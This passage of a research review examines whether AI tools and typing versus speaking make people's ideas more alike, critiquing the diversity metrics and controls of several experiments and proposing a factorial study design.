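The participants were students in a technology strategy course at Columbia Business School. Before a class, they read a business case and could debate it with CAiSEY, an AI tool that Wang had built with former students. The student took a position on an open question, such as what Netflix should prioritise in its content strategy, and the AI argued the opposite. Students chose whether to speak or type in each debate. In total, 203 students held 957 debates on 16 cases, 458 by speaking and 499 by typing.

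People who like talking may also have more ideas, so simply comparing spoken and typed debates could mislead. Modi Jain and Wang therefore used user and case fixed effects to compare each student's spoken debates with the same student's typed ones, while adjusting for some cases giving everyone more to say. This was possible because 186 of the 203 students used both modes.

| Measure of the student's own messages | Spoken debates compared with typed ones |
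|---|---|
| Number of messages | +1.49 |
| Number of words | +263 |
| Type-token ratio | −0.114 |
| Difference in meaning from the case reading | +0.005 (not significant) |
| Semantic diversity | +1.40 |
| Semantic diversity, adjusted for length | +0.178 |

The overall average of 375 words implies about 249 words in a typed debate and 512 in a spoken one. Speakers also repeated words more, though the type-token ratio exaggerates the difference because it falls as a text gets longer. Speech was only slightly less varied on another vocabulary measure, which the researchers adjusted for length.

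They found no difference in originality, which they defined as distance from the case reading. Two students who made the same argument would both count as original if it wasn't in the reading.

The paper's main conclusion, that people explore a wider range of ideas when they talk, rests on the semantic diversity score.

### What the diversity score measures

To calculate the score, the software cuts everything the student said into passages of 50 words. A new passage starts every 25 words, so neighbouring passages share half their words. The software turns each passage into an embedding and calculates the cosine similarity of every pair. It then divides each similarity by the total, so that they add up to 1, and takes the entropy of the results:

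H = −Σ *p* ln *p*,

where *p* is one pair's share of the total similarity.

Entropy measures how evenly similarity is spread across the pairs. It is highest when all pairs are equally similar, whether that similarity is high or low, and its maximum is the natural logarithm of the number of pairs. The example below uses four passages, which make six pairs, and ignores the overlap between neighbours.

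| Content of the four passages | Similarity of the pairs | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The same passage four times | 1.0 (all six) | 1.79 |
| Two topics, two passages on each | 0.7 (two pairs), 0.1 (four) | 1.38 |
| The same two topics, with stock phrases in every passage | 0.9 (two pairs), 0.3 (four) | 1.64 |
| Four unrelated topics | 0.1 (all six) | 1.79 |

A student who repeats one passage four times gets the same score as a student who covers four unrelated topics, and both score higher than a student who covers two topics. Stock phrases such as "I think" and "you know" can also raise the score by making the similarities more even.

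The overlap between neighbouring passages adds to the problem. Because they share words, they are fairly similar even in a wide-ranging debate, while distant passages have little in common. This unevenness lowers the score. Someone who said the same 25-word sentence 30 times would score almost exactly the maximum. At a given length, a higher score may therefore mean a narrower debate.

Length has an even larger effect, because longer debates have more pairs and so a higher maximum. The paper's transcripts of two debates about Netflix show how much of the difference can come from length.

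| | Typed debate | Spoken debate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 384 | 762 | 378 |
| Passages | 16 | 31 | 15 |
| Pairs of passages | 120 | 465 | 345 |
| Maximum possible score | 4.79 | 6.14 | 1.35 |
| Reported score | 4.51 | 5.82 | 1.31 |

Modi Jain and Wang attribute the spoken debate's higher score to its wider range of proposals. But the difference in length alone raises the maximum score by 1.35, slightly more than the reported gap of 1.31. In the full data, the maximum is about 3.8 for a debate of 249 words and about 5.3 for one of 512 words, so length could also account for the entire unadjusted difference of 1.40.

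### Adjusting for length

Because their score depended heavily on length, the researchers subtracted a straight-line trend. Spoken debates still scored 0.178 higher (p < 0.001). At the average length of 375 words, about 30 more words would raise the maximum score by that much.

The paper adjusts for length with a straight line, but the maximum score rises more slowly as debates get longer. It rises by 1.44 from 250 to 500 words, but by only 0.83 from 500 to 750. Suppose that every debate scored its maximum, so that speaking had no effect except through length. If three typed debates had 150, 250 and 350 words and three spoken ones had 300, 500 and 700, the paper's method would still score the spoken debates 0.06 higher after adjustment. If the spoken debates had 200, 500 and 800 words, it would score them 0.03 lower. The size and direction of the error depend on how the lengths are distributed,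 and errors as small as these would explain only part of the 0.178.

Another flaw in the adjustment works against the paper's conclusion. Modi Jain and Wang removed the trend with length from the scores before comparing the two modes. That first step also removes some of any real difference between the modes, so the method isn't equivalent to controlling for length in a single regression, although they describe it that way. For variety of vocabulary, their method gives −0.042, while a single regression gives −0.105. For semantic diversity, a single regression would probably have given about 0.36.

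Even with a perfect adjustment for length, the score would tend to rise with repetition, and the spoken debates were more repetitive. The result therefore doesn't show that talking led students to a wider range of ideas, although it may have. The researchers have released anonymised data and code, so someone could test this by taking the same number of words from each debate and calculating the average distance between passages, or by counting the distinct arguments.

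In OpenAI's *What Changes When Class Prep Talks Back?*, an interview about the tool, Wang says that voice produced about 70% more divergent thinking at the same length. The paper contains no such figure, and 0.178 is only 3% to 4% of the scores in the two Netflix debates.

### What else differed between the debates

Fixed effects remove stable differences between students, but not changes in how a student feels from week to week. The same student may choose to talk when she has a lot to say about Netflix and type a few lines when she is short of time. Modi Jain and Wang point out that students switched modes between successive debates 52.8% of the time, about as often as coin flips would. That is evidence against habit, but it doesn't show that the choice was unrelated to what students had to say, because someone who talked only when a case interested her would also switch often.

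The two modes may also have used different models. The paper reports that the case materials, prompts and opposing strategy were the same. But according to OpenAI, the spoken version runs on its Realtime API, a service for live voice conversation, while the typed option uses OpenAI language models. If these models argued differently, that could have changed how students responded.

The results table labels the spoken format "Walk-and-Talk". If the speakers did walk, that would be a serious confound, because walking may itself help people come up with ideas. But the article doesn't mention them walking, and in the OpenAI interview CAiSEY's product lead describes the tool as "a conversation at home with your materials". The label may just be a name for the voice option.

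The Netflix transcripts suggest another reason typed debates might seem narrower. The paper quotes the typed debater's phrase "To clarify, I am not recommending" as evidence that typing favours refinement. But she was correcting the AI, which had misread her position and later challenged her with her own suggestion. The spoken debater devoted three messages in a row to using AI in production. A reader counting proposals might find at least as many in the typed debate, where the debater also recommends lesser-known talent, fewer sports partnerships and a premium fee for new films.

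More fundamentally, the score measures only how broad one person's contribution to one debate is. If talking led every student to make the same eight arguments about Netflix, their debates would be broad but nearly identical, like the lists in the brick example.

*How AI Is Changing the Way Students Learn* (Sperling, 2025) quotes Wang as saying that typed conversations led to "a lot more convergence in terms of their thinking". A Columbia Business School article about the study has a section headed "It's Not the AI, It's the Interface". The paper supports neither statement, because it doesn't measure convergence between students and has no group without AI. Many students debated the same question, so a researcher could use the paper's data to test the claim about convergence. They could check whether pairs of students who typed about Netflix gave more similar arguments than pairs who spoke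 about it, using equal amounts of text from each.

### Can typing explain the earlier results?

In most of the experiments described so far, both groups typed, so typing alone can't explain why people with AI gave more similar answers. If typing raises similarity scores by 0.05, that 0.05 is in both groups' scores and cancels out when the researcher subtracts one from the other.

The same reply applies to two of the studies that Modi Jain and Wang cite as evidence of homogenisation. Wenger and Kenett compared written answers from models with written answers from people. *The Basic B*** Effect* compared people's choices with those of AI agents, and neither set of choices was written text. A study would have this confound if it compared people typing to a chatbot with people talking to each other, because the groups would differ in both modality and partner.

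People who use a chatbot do extra typing and reading that the group without AI doesn't do, so comparing the two groups can't rule out that any long exchange on a screen would narrow people's ideas. But in the experiments by Padmakumar and He, by Wan and Kalman, and by Maier and colleagues, the content of what people read seemed to matter more than the amount. The exchange itself could still add to the similarity in some tasks.

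The other doubt is that AI might make people's work more alike when they type but not when they talk, which researchers call an interaction effect between AI and modality. In that case, the typing experiments would still be correct about typing but would overstate the effect on people who mostly use voice.

Modi Jain and Wang's design can't detect an interaction, even with a perfect measure of similarity. Suppose that people who type to an AI have an average similarity of 0.36 and people who talk to it have 0.31. If the averages without AI are 0.30 for typing and 0.25 for talking, AI adds 0.06 to each. If they are 0.30 and 0.31, AI adds 0.06 to typing and nothing to talking. A study in which everyone uses AI would measure only the 0.36 and 0.31, which are consistent with both possibilities.

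### Studies that randomly assigned voice or text

Randomly assigning people to speak or type would at least remove self-selection. In autumn 2025, Wuttke, Lang and colleagues (2026, *AI Conversational Interviewing*) randomly assigned 1,039 people to speak to an AI interviewer, type to it or choose between the two. The interviews were about migration policy in Germany. Respondents averaged 609 words in spoken interviews and 300 in typed ones, which is close to the two-to-one ratio in the Columbia debates.

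The comparison has several weaknesses. Only 571 people had complete interviews that the researchers could match to their survey answers, and dropout was concentrated among those who had to speak, so the remaining speakers were probably more comfortable with voice than the average participant. The figures for each mode also appear to combine people who chose it with people the researchers assigned to it. Wuttke and colleagues warn that they compared two systems as well as two modalities, since speakers talked to GPT Realtime (August 2025 version) and typists wrote to GPT-4o (November 2024 version). Speakers and the AI could also interrupt each other.

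The study shows how much people's style varied, but doesn't report whether they raised the same ideas. Scores on a standard readability scale varied much more for typed answers than for spoken ones, with standard deviations of 34.8 and 9.2. This is the opposite of what one would expect if typing made people alike, but a few people who left out full stops could have produced most of the difference, because a readability formula counts their answers as very long sentences. The average typed sentence had 29.3 words and the average spoken one 17.9, but the medians were close, at 19.0 and 17.3.

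The interviews could provide a better test. The researchers divided the transcripts into 16,034 short segments and sorted these into 12 topics, such as housing and the labour market. They used the topics to compare supporters of different parties, but the same coding could be used to test whether two people who typed raised the same topics more often than two people who spoke. The result would still be weak evidence about the effects of AI suggestions, because the interviewer had instructions to stay neutral and let people give their own views.

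An earlier study with the same main title, *AI Conversational Interviewing* (2024), let people choose between speaking and typing. Spoken answers were three times as long as typed ones (63 versus 21 tokens, the short pieces of text that language models process) but possibly less elaborate. One respondent's focus on writing good sentences got in the way of developing her answer.

A larger trial randomly assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT by text, with a neutral voice or with a more engaging voice. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) explains that each person was also assigned one of three kinds of daily conversation, some personal and some more practical. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) measures outcomes such as loneliness, emotional dependence and time with other people, but not ideas. The trial shows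 that researchers can randomise voice and text on a large scale. Using two voices is also a useful precaution, because a voice assistant may differ from a text chatbot in personality as well as in sound.

Wang's team has run its own randomised trial, but the trial did not compare voice with text. Martin (2026), in *AICoP*, reports that 760 students each used CAiSEY in two of twelve class sessions, chosen at random. Students who had used it twice before the midpoint were 18% more likely to say they felt more comfortable participating in class.

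### Why AI might affect speakers differently

Speech may lead to less convergence than writing, partly because people can't paste a spoken reply. In the writing experiments, much of the added similarity came from the AI's own words, and a speaker who wants to use an AI's suggestion usually has to reword it. But speakers can still repeat the AI's ideas, and in Yakura and colleagues' picture-guessing game, people even picked up words from a chatbot's typed messages and used them in their own speech.

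People might also be less critical of what they hear. Shi and Xue (2026) argue in *Voice Modality, Engagement, and Trust Calibration in Human-AI Co-Creation* that voice removes the friction that normally makes people think carefully, while making them feel they have already done so. If they are right, speakers would accept more of the AI's suggestions, which the blending model represents as a larger weight on a narrow source.

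Text also did better than speech in a 2005 experiment by Wang and Nass, long before LLMs. People gave more creative answers to open-ended questions when the computer presented its output as text than when it spoke, according to *The State of Speech in HCI* (2018), a review of research on speech interfaces. That experiment was about how people receive the computer's output, whereas Modi Jain and Wang's explanation is about how people express themselves. Since a voice assistant changes both, the two effects could partly cancel out. The 2005 result is also about how creative individual answers were, so it isn't direct evidence of whether people's answers resembled each other.

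The AI's answers may change too. *Should We Type or Talk to LLM Agents?* (2026) tested five fairly small models on questions rephrased to resemble casual speech, with fillers and false starts. Accuracy fell by 4.5 percentage points on average, compared with 2.2 points when the questions sounded like a prepared talk. The largest drop was 20.3 points, for Qwen3-8B on a programming test. People who ramble in their own ways might get more varied answers, or a model might give its most common answer when a request is unclear. The tests measured only accuracy, so they don't show which is more likely.

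## AI compared with human partners and other tools

The extra reading and typing that chatbot users do might itself make their work more alike. Researchers can test this with an active control, a comparison group that gets help from another source, such as a human partner or a search engine. Ideally, only the source of help differs between the groups.

An active control also measures a more specific effect than a comparison with people working alone. In the blending model, adding any second source accounts for part of the fall in variance. Comparing AI users with people who have human partners removes that part, leaving only the effect of the AI's narrowness.

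### A person or GPT-4o as the partner

In *Collaborating with AI Agents*, Ju and Aral (2026) randomly assigned partners to 2,234 Americans in an October 2024 experiment. Of these, 976 worked with another participant and 1,258 worked with an AI agent that ran on the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Participants had 40 minutes to make as many ads as they could for a think tank's annual report. Each ad had an image, a headline, a main text and a description.

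Both groups used the same interface, with a chat window beside a shared editor. The agent could send messages, rewrite any part of the text, and choose or generate images, but only people could submit the finished ads. The researchers instructed the agent to chat informally and pass for human, and told participants only after the task whether their partner was a person or an AI.

Participants produced 11,024 ads. Ju and Aral measured the cosine distance between each ad's text and the centroid of all texts in the same condition, and averaged these distances for each person. The average distance was 0.094 lower with an AI partner than with a human one (95% confidence interval roughly 0.082 to 0.106), meaning the texts were more alike. The reported standard error implies a difference of about 0.7 standard deviations, which is large, though averaging several ads per person tends to increase such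 figures.

The fall was around 31% of the regression's intercept, which was 0.303. This percentage is only a rough guide because the intercept is a prediction for a baseline age and sex, not the average for human teams. For the number of ads per person, the paper gives both the intercept and the average, and they differ noticeably (4.60 and 3.85).

Independent raters preferred the text of the ads made with AI by 0.32 points on a seven-point scale, but preferred the human teams' images by 0.14 points. When the researchers ran about 2,000 of the ads on the social media platform X, the ads made with AI and those made by human teams performed about equally well.

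Everyone had a partner to type to, so having one can't explain the difference in diversity. But the two groups exchanged different amounts of text.

| | Human partner | AI partner |
|---|---|---|
| Messages per minute in a session | 1.05 to 1.32 | 3.53 to 4.20 |
| Text edits per minute in a session | 64 to 78 | 10 to 12 |
| Share of the text that the partner wrote | 50% | 58% |
| People who identified their partner correctly | 57.4% | 94.5% |

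The ranges cover the early, middle and late parts of the sessions. Sessions with the agent had about three times as many messages, so the experiment doesn't fully rule out the possibility that AI users converge because they exchange more text. But more text should make strangers' ads more alike only if the text is similar across sessions, or if chatting leaves people too little attention to get past the obvious ideas.

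Unfinished ads may also account for some of the gap. People with an AI partner were 15 to 17 percentage points more likely to fill in each part of an ad's text. An ad with no headline or description probably has an unusual embedding, which would make the human teams' ads look more diverse. The agent's instructions also limited the main text to one sentence, which would make ads from different sessions similar in form.

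Participants submitted an average of about five ads each, but the diversity measure doesn't separate the variety within one person's ads from the differences between people. The AI may have made each person's ads more repetitive, made different people's ads more alike, or done both, and further analysis of the data could distinguish these possibilities.

### Delegation and talk about the task

Among people with an AI partner, those who let the agent write more of the text produced less diverse ads. The coefficient was −0.083 for going from no delegation to full delegation, so diversity was about 0.008 lower for every ten percentage points more text the agent wrote. This is only an association, because people chose how much to delegate, and those with less distinctive ideas may have delegated more.

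Even taken at face value, delegation explains only about half of the 0.094 gap between the groups. The agent wrote 58% of the text on average. If the relationship stayed linear down to zero, people who let the agent write nothing would have scored about 0.048 higher than the average AI user. Unfinished ads and ideas that people took from the chat could account for some of the rest. The measure of delegation is also imperfect, because it counts any sudden addition of more than ten characters as the agent's writing, which could include text that a person pasted in.

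Ju and Aral also state that teams with more task-oriented communication, such as suggestions and planning, showed "no diversity collapse". Their regression doesn't support this. Among people with an AI partner, the estimated link between task-oriented talk and diversity was slightly negative (−0.024) and too small to distinguish from zero. Teams that talked mostly about the task therefore seem to have lost about as much diversity as other human-AI teams. To show that they lost none, the researchers would have to compare them with human teams.

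### What the human teams can't show

Nobody in the experiment worked alone, so it can't show whether a human partner makes people's work more or less diverse. The blending model predicts less diverse work, but two people who disagree may arrive at ideas that neither would have had alone. If human partners do increase diversity, the AI group could have been as diverse as people working alone and still have scored below the human teams.

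Because 94.5% of the people with an AI partner recognised it as an AI, the effect of what the agent wrote is also mixed with the effect of knowing a machine wrote it. People might accept a machine's headline without discussion but negotiate over a person's. Only 56 respondents believed the agent was human, too few for a useful comparison.

The experiment used one model with one set of instructions, for one advertiser. All 1,258 people who worked with AI had the same partner, whereas the 976 people in human teams had different partners with different experiences. Some of the convergence may therefore come from sharing a partner rather than from the partner being an AI. The ads might also have converged if all 1,258 people had worked with the same human copywriter.

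### ChatGPT or a deck of cards

Anderson and colleagues used a control that was also the same for everyone, Oblique Strategies. This is a deck of cards by the artists Brian Eno and Peter Schmidt, with advice such as "Turn it upside down" and "How would someone else do it?" Each participant completed two tasks with ChatGPT (GPT-3.5, mostly the August 2023 version) and two with a web version of the deck, with eight minutes for each task. The tasks included improving a stuffed toy, improving a jigsaw puzzle, and imagining what would happen if gravity became very weak. The analysis includes 33 of the 36 people recruited.

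| | ChatGPT | Cards | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the group's average | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.038 |
| Distance from the person's own average | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.352 |
| Number of ideas | 8.39 | 7.32 | 0.044 |
| Number of categories covered | 8.58 | 6.77 | 0.001 |
| Ideas that nobody else had | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.108 |

People's ideas were 0.47 standard deviations closer to the group's average when they used ChatGPT than when they used the other tool. Each person's own ideas were about equally spread out with both tools. Anderson and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT gave different people similar ideas, rather than making each person fixate on a narrow set.

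That explanation fits how people used ChatGPT. Of the 36 people recruited, 31 pasted the task into it word for word, which had much the same effect as the button in Doshi and Hauser's experiment. Only one person copied a whole reply unchanged, and about two-thirds wrote down some ideas of their own first.

The statistical evidence is weaker than it looks. The distances from the group's average are much smaller than those from a person's own average. This is odd, because one person's ideas usually resemble each other at least as much as they resemble a stranger's. The researchers probably averaged each person's ideas before comparing them with the group. A longer list would then have an average closer to the centre, because more of the differences between its ideas cancel out. A rough calculation suggests that one extra idea per list could lower the distance from the group's average by about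 0.02, which is half of the gap.

Ideas written with ChatGPT were also about 28% longer, not counting common filler words, and longer texts tend to look more alike. The researchers found no significant difference when they counted ideas that nobody else had, a measure that doesn't use embeddings. But with only 33 people, that test could easily have missed a real difference.

The cards are an active control, but they don't match the amount of reading, since a card has a few words and ChatGPT's replies can run to paragraphs. The comparison does show that people can use a shared source without their ideas converging much. Anderson and colleagues had thought the deck might cause *more* convergence than ChatGPT, because it has a small, fixed set of cards. They suggest it didn't because a card is far from a finished answer. To get from "Turn it upside down" to a better jigsaw puzzle, people have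 to supply most of the idea themselves, and they do so in different ways. In the blending model, the card gets very little weight.

Participants' own impressions were consistent with this. They credited themselves with 64% of the responsibility for their ideas when they used the cards and 48% when they used ChatGPT. One said that ChatGPT "allowed me to turn my brain off".

### ChatGPT or a web search

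A search engine is closer to a chatbot, because it returns text about the problem. Lee and Chung (2024) asked people to think of gifts, invent toys and find new uses for household items, and randomly assigned them to use ChatGPT, a web search or neither. In *A comment on "An Empirical Investigation of the Impact of ChatGPT on Creativity"*, Prochazka, Zhou and colleagues (2025) reran Lee and Chung's analysis and confirmed the main result, that raters found the ideas produced with ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) more creative. The effects ranged from 0.32 to 1.88 standard deviations.

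In *ChatGPT Decreases Idea Diversity in Brainstorming*, Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2025) then examined how much the ideas differed. This is the reanalysis in which only 6% of the toys invented with ChatGPT were unique. Ideas were less diverse with ChatGPT across five experiments, significantly so in 37 of 45 comparisons, according to the Mack Institute's *New in Nature*. The 45 comparisons can't all be independent evidence, because they come from only five experiments and so must reuse the same ideas.

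Nine people used ChatGPT to invent a toy that had to involve a brick and a fan, and they independently chose the same name, "Build-a-Breeze Castle". Reading and typing on a screen can't plausibly explain the shared name, so it almost certainly came from ChatGPT.

Axios' *Study* (2025) reports that people who combined their own ideas with web searches produced the most "unique concepts" in the toy task. If so, reading outside material did not by itself make the toys converge. But Axios gives no figure for the search group, and it defines a unique concept as one or more ideas that overlap with no others in the set. A larger group can produce more unique concepts without being more diverse. The result therefore suggests that searching did less harm to diversity than ChatGPT did, but it is weaker evidence that searching increased diversity.

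The same article says that GPT-4 gave more diverse ideas than GPT-3.5 but still fell well short of people. Both models are now old.

The convergence may have been so strong because people contributed little. In one of Lee and Chung's experiments, Prochazka and colleagues found no link between how long ChatGPT users took and how creative their ideas were (r = −0.079, p = 0.449), and they take this as a sign that human effort added little. Time is a crude measure of effort, since distractions can also slow people down. But if most people passed on ChatGPT's ideas with few changes, their toys were similar mainly because ChatGPT's answers varied little.

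A search engine isn't a neutral control either, since people who enter the same words often see the same pages. PsyPost describes an experiment in which students listed uses for objects with or without Google. Google helped individuals think of more uses for an umbrella, for which it offered many suggestions, but not for a shield. But according to the headline, fixation from Google searches hurt a team's ability to innovate. If searching also narrows a group's ideas, comparing ChatGPT with a search engine will understate ChatGPT's total effect.

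*Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna and colleagues, 2025) also includes a search group, though it is better known for its brain recordings than for its text analysis. The researchers asked 54 people to write essays with ChatGPT, a search engine or neither, with 18 people in each group. Essays within each group shared similar phrases and topics. This suggests that search engines, like ChatGPT, may draw writers towards common material, but 18 people per group are too few to show reliably which does so more. In a published comment, critics objected to the small sample, the analysis of the brain recordings and inconsistencies in the reported results.

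In *The Effects of Generative AI on Design Fixation and Divergent Thinking*, Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues (2024) asked 60 people to sketch ideas for a chatbot's avatar after seeing an example. Some used an AI image generator, some used image search and the rest had no help. Compared with people who had no help, those with the image generator produced fewer, less varied and less original ideas, and kept closer to the example. The researchers measured variety within each person's sketches. But people who stay close to the same example will also tend to draw similar things, so the study gives indirect evidence of convergence between people.

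### AI ideas in a chain of human ideas

In one large experiment, AI ideas had the opposite effect. Ashkinaze, Mendelsohn and colleagues asked 844 volunteers for creative uses for a tire, a shoe and other everyday objects (*How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas*, 2024). Before giving one idea of their own for an object, people ranked a set of example ideas by creativity.

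In the control condition, the examples were the six most recent ideas from earlier participants in the same condition. In the other conditions, a few or many of the examples came from ChatGPT (GPT-3.5), with or without a label identifying their source. The researchers prompted the model to write ideas about as long as people's, so the amount of reading was much better matched than in the experiments with partners, cards or search engines.

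Each person's idea became an example for people later in the same chain of 20 responses. The first person in each chain saw ideas from an older dataset.

With many AI examples, the ideas people submitted were more diverse than in the control condition. Cliff's delta, which runs from −1 to 1 with 0 meaning no difference, was 0.31 when the AI ideas had labels and 0.26 when they didn't. With few AI examples, diversity clearly increased only without labels, and the increase was much smaller (0.11). The originality of individual ideas did not change.

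The trend within the chains helps explain this. In the control condition, ideas became more alike as a chain went on. The distance between them fell by 0.39 points per step on a 100-point scale, or about seven points over a whole chain. With many AI examples, the slope was 0.53 points higher without labels and 0.57 points higher with them, which put it slightly above zero. Ashkinaze and colleagues describe this as diversity developing faster, but the AI ideas seem mainly to have stopped diversity from falling.

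People in the control condition read ideas by others who had just read much the same ideas, so each chain tended to settle on a few themes. ChatGPT had not seen the chain, so its ideas interrupted this narrowing. This may not be the whole explanation, because the overall diversity score also compares ideas from separate chains, whose members never saw each other's work.

This result is compatible with the others because the AI replaced different things. In Ju and Aral's experiment, it replaced a different human partner for each person. Here it replaced some of the examples from a small group that was already converging, and an idea from a narrow source can add variety to an even narrower pool.

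Participants in Ashkinaze and colleagues' experiment also used the AI differently. They couldn't ask it for more ideas or a finished answer, and they had to rank the examples before writing. Ashkinaze and colleagues suggest that actively working with an LLM may reduce diversity while merely seeing its ideas increases it, but their experiment didn't include active use, so it can't test this directly. Doshi and Hauser's writers also had limited control over the AI, and their stories converged. However, the unaided writers in that experiment saw no examples, whereas everyone in Ashkinaze and colleagues' experiment saw some.

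A further condition, in which some chains received ideas from people outside the chain instead of from ChatGPT, could show whether the benefit came from AI or simply from new material. If the outsiders' ideas increased diversity more than ChatGPT's did, AI would be the less effective remedy for convergence within a group.

The volunteers may also have differed from typical chatbot users. About 41% came through a newsletter for creative professionals, and none were paid, so they were probably more interested in finding their own answer than people in a paid study would be.

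### An effect of AI or of a shared source

Outside help alone does not seem to produce the convergence that AI users show. People with human partners, cards or web searches also had help, but their ideas generally remained more varied than those of AI users. Ju and Aral provide the strongest evidence because their experiment was large and both groups worked on the same screen. The evidence from cards and web searches supports the same conclusion, but the card experiment was small and the search comparison has no published figure for how much the two groups differed.

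The amount of text people read is harder to rule out as a cause with these controls alone, because AI users usually read more than the comparison group. Experiments that match the amount of reading more closely, such as Padmakumar and He's comparison of two models, suggest that what people read matters more than how much they read. In the chain experiments, people read similar numbers of short examples, and diversity was lower when all the examples came from a group of people whose responses were converging.

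These results support the view that people's texts tend to become more alike when one widely shared AI model replaces a varied source of writing help. They don't show that this happens because a machine wrote the suggestions, since equally repetitive suggestions from a person might have the same effect.

The size of the effect therefore depends on what AI replaces. Someone who gives up conversations with many colleagues for a chatbot may lose more variety than someone who used to copy the first search result. The existing experiments can't show whether replacing people with AI would matter as much in speech, because even the human partners in Ju and Aral's experiment communicated by typing.

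## An experiment that would separate AI from writing

To find out how much of the convergence is due to AI and how much to writing, researchers would have to vary both in the same experiment. They could randomly assign people to four groups: speaking alone, writing alone, speaking with AI and writing with AI. Everyone would do the same task, such as listing uses for a brick, and the researchers would measure how similar people's answers are within each group.

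Statisticians call this a two-by-two factorial design. According to *Factorial clinical trials in the presence and absence of plausible statistical interactions* (2026), a review of methods for medical trials, Fisher first recommended factorial experiments for agriculture 100 years ago.

### Four groups

Suppose the average similarity within each group came out as follows. All the numbers are invented.

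| | Without AI | With AI | Effect of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Writing | 0.44 | 0.60 | 0.16 |
| Effect of writing | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.06 (interaction) |

AI raises similarity by 0.16 when people write and by 0.10 when they speak. Writing without AI raises it by 0.04. The interaction is the difference between the two effects of AI, 0.16 − 0.10 = 0.06.

The gap between speaking alone and writing with AI is 0.20. Of this, 0.04 is the effect of writing without AI, 0.10 is the effect of AI in speech, and 0.06 appears only when people write and use AI together, so it doesn't belong to either factor alone. One could attribute 0.16 of the gap to AI or 0.10 to writing, but these add up to 0.26 because both include the 0.06.

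An experiment in which everyone types would show only the 0.16 difference between writing with and without AI. One in which everyone uses AI, like Modi Jain and Wang's, could at best show the 0.10 difference between writing and speaking with AI.

If the interaction were zero, the results of the typing experiments would apply to voice too. If AI had no effect in speech, its effect in writing would depend entirely on the medium, which is the strongest version of Modi Jain and Wang's argument. The interaction could also be negative. If people question what they hear less than what they read, as Shi and Xue suggest, AI might affect speakers more than writers.

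Researchers often report a main effect, which averages over the other factor. Here the main effect of AI is 0.13, the average of 0.10 for speaking and 0.16 for typing. This average fits people who speak half the time and type the other half. For people who type nine times out of ten, about 0.15 would be closer.

Many researchers leave the interaction out of the analysis. Muralidharan, Romero and Wüthrich (2025), in *Factorial Designs, Model Selection, and (Incorrect) Inference in Randomized Experiments*, found that 19 of 27 factorial experiments in leading economics journals did this. Omitting the interaction gives the tests more power if it is zero but can mislead if it isn't. In the example, it would lead researchers to attribute 0.13 of the gap to AI and 0.07 to writing, although writing without AI adds only 0.04. Nothing would look wrong, because the two figures add up to the correct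 total of 0.20.

### Keeping the groups comparable

The large trial described earlier, which randomly assigned people to use ChatGPT by text or voice for 28 days, shows how easily the groups can differ in other ways. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* reports that people in the voice groups could still type, because the platform had no way to stop them. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* adds that people averaged 4.35 minutes a day with the text version, 5.56 with the neutral voice and 6.16 with the engaging voice. The voice groups therefore spent 28% to 42% more time with the AI. Nearly 70% of participants had never used ChatGPT's voice mode before, so novelty may also have had an effect.

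An experiment on similarity should block typing in the speech groups and give everyone a practice session. It should also fix the number of AI suggestions instead of the time, because people could see very different amounts of material in the same time. According to work by Walther that Wan and Kalman mention, early comparisons of face-to-face and text-based communication reached misleading conclusions about text because they matched the two on resources that weren't equivalent. A likely example is giving people ten minutes to type or ten minutes to talk.

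Both AI groups should use the same version of the same model, with software that turns speech into text and the replies back into speech, because a separate voice model might give different suggestions. The researchers also have to decide whether speakers can see a running list of their ideas. Writers have one automatically, and the conflicting results of Hao's and Jung's experiments suggest that seeing a list matters. If speakers don't get one, the measured effect of writing will include the benefit of having a list.

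Participants assigned to work without AI might also use it secretly. This would probably be more common among writers, who can paste a chatbot's answer, than among speakers, who have to read it aloud. Secret use would make the answers of people writing alone look more alike and hide part of AI's effect in writing. Supervised sessions would mostly prevent it.

### Extra groups for other explanations

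Comparing the four basic groups can't show why AI has an effect. To learn that, researchers would need to add groups or conditions that each test a different explanation.

| Addition | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| A human partner | Working with any partner makes people converge |
| Human-written ideas, matched with the AI's in number and quality | Seeing any good examples narrows people's ideas |
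| The same AI ideas, heard or read | How people take ideas in matters, not whether they speak or type |
| One AI source or a varied one | People converge because they share a source |
| True or false labels of who wrote the ideas | Believing that a machine wrote the ideas changes how people use them |
| A later test without AI | People only copied, and their own thinking didn't change |

Ju and Aral's experiment is a model for the first addition, but the human partners in it typed. A spoken version would put two people on a call and limit how many suggestions each partner could make, so that an AI partner doesn't contribute far more than a human one.

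For the matched ideas, researchers would collect uses for a brick from people and from an AI, have raters score them all, and assemble a human set and an AI set with the same number of ideas, the same length and the same average quality. Ashkinaze and colleagues did part of this by matching the length. If people's ideas converge more after they read the AI set than after they read the human set, having examples to read can't be the whole explanation.

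The two sets would probably still differ in variety, which seemed to matter in Wan and Kalman's persona experiment. A direct test would use narrow and varied sets from people, and narrow and varied sets from AI. If narrow human sets caused as much convergence as narrow AI sets, it would matter little whether the ideas came from people or AI.

The varied condition should also give each person a different set of ideas. If everyone saw the same six very different ideas, they might all hand in those six, as Ann, Ben and Cara did.

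Comparing the effects of reading and hearing the AI's ideas would require another two-by-two design within the AI condition. Some people would read the ideas and others would hear a recording of the same words. Half of each group would then speak their own ideas and half would type them. This would separate the effect of hearing ideas from the effect of speaking them, since a voice assistant introduces both together. Unlike listeners, readers can look back at an earlier idea, so each written idea should stay on the screen only as long as its recording lasts.

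### What people believe about the source

Ashkinaze and colleagues labelled the AI ideas for only some people, so they could separate the effect of the ideas from the effect of knowing that a machine produced them. They found no overall effect of labels, but labels seemed to matter for people who rated their own creativity low. Among these people, seeing many AI ideas instead of a few increased borrowing more when the ideas had no labels, by 0.65 standard deviations (p = 0.03). People who rated themselves highly creative borrowed about equally whether or not the ideas were labelled.

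The researchers measured borrowing as the similarity between a person's idea and the closest AI idea they saw. This score would rise with the number of examples even if nobody borrowed, because more examples mean more chances of a close match. Comparing labelled and unlabelled sets of the same size avoids this problem, so the result about labels is more reliable than a comparison of many examples with few.

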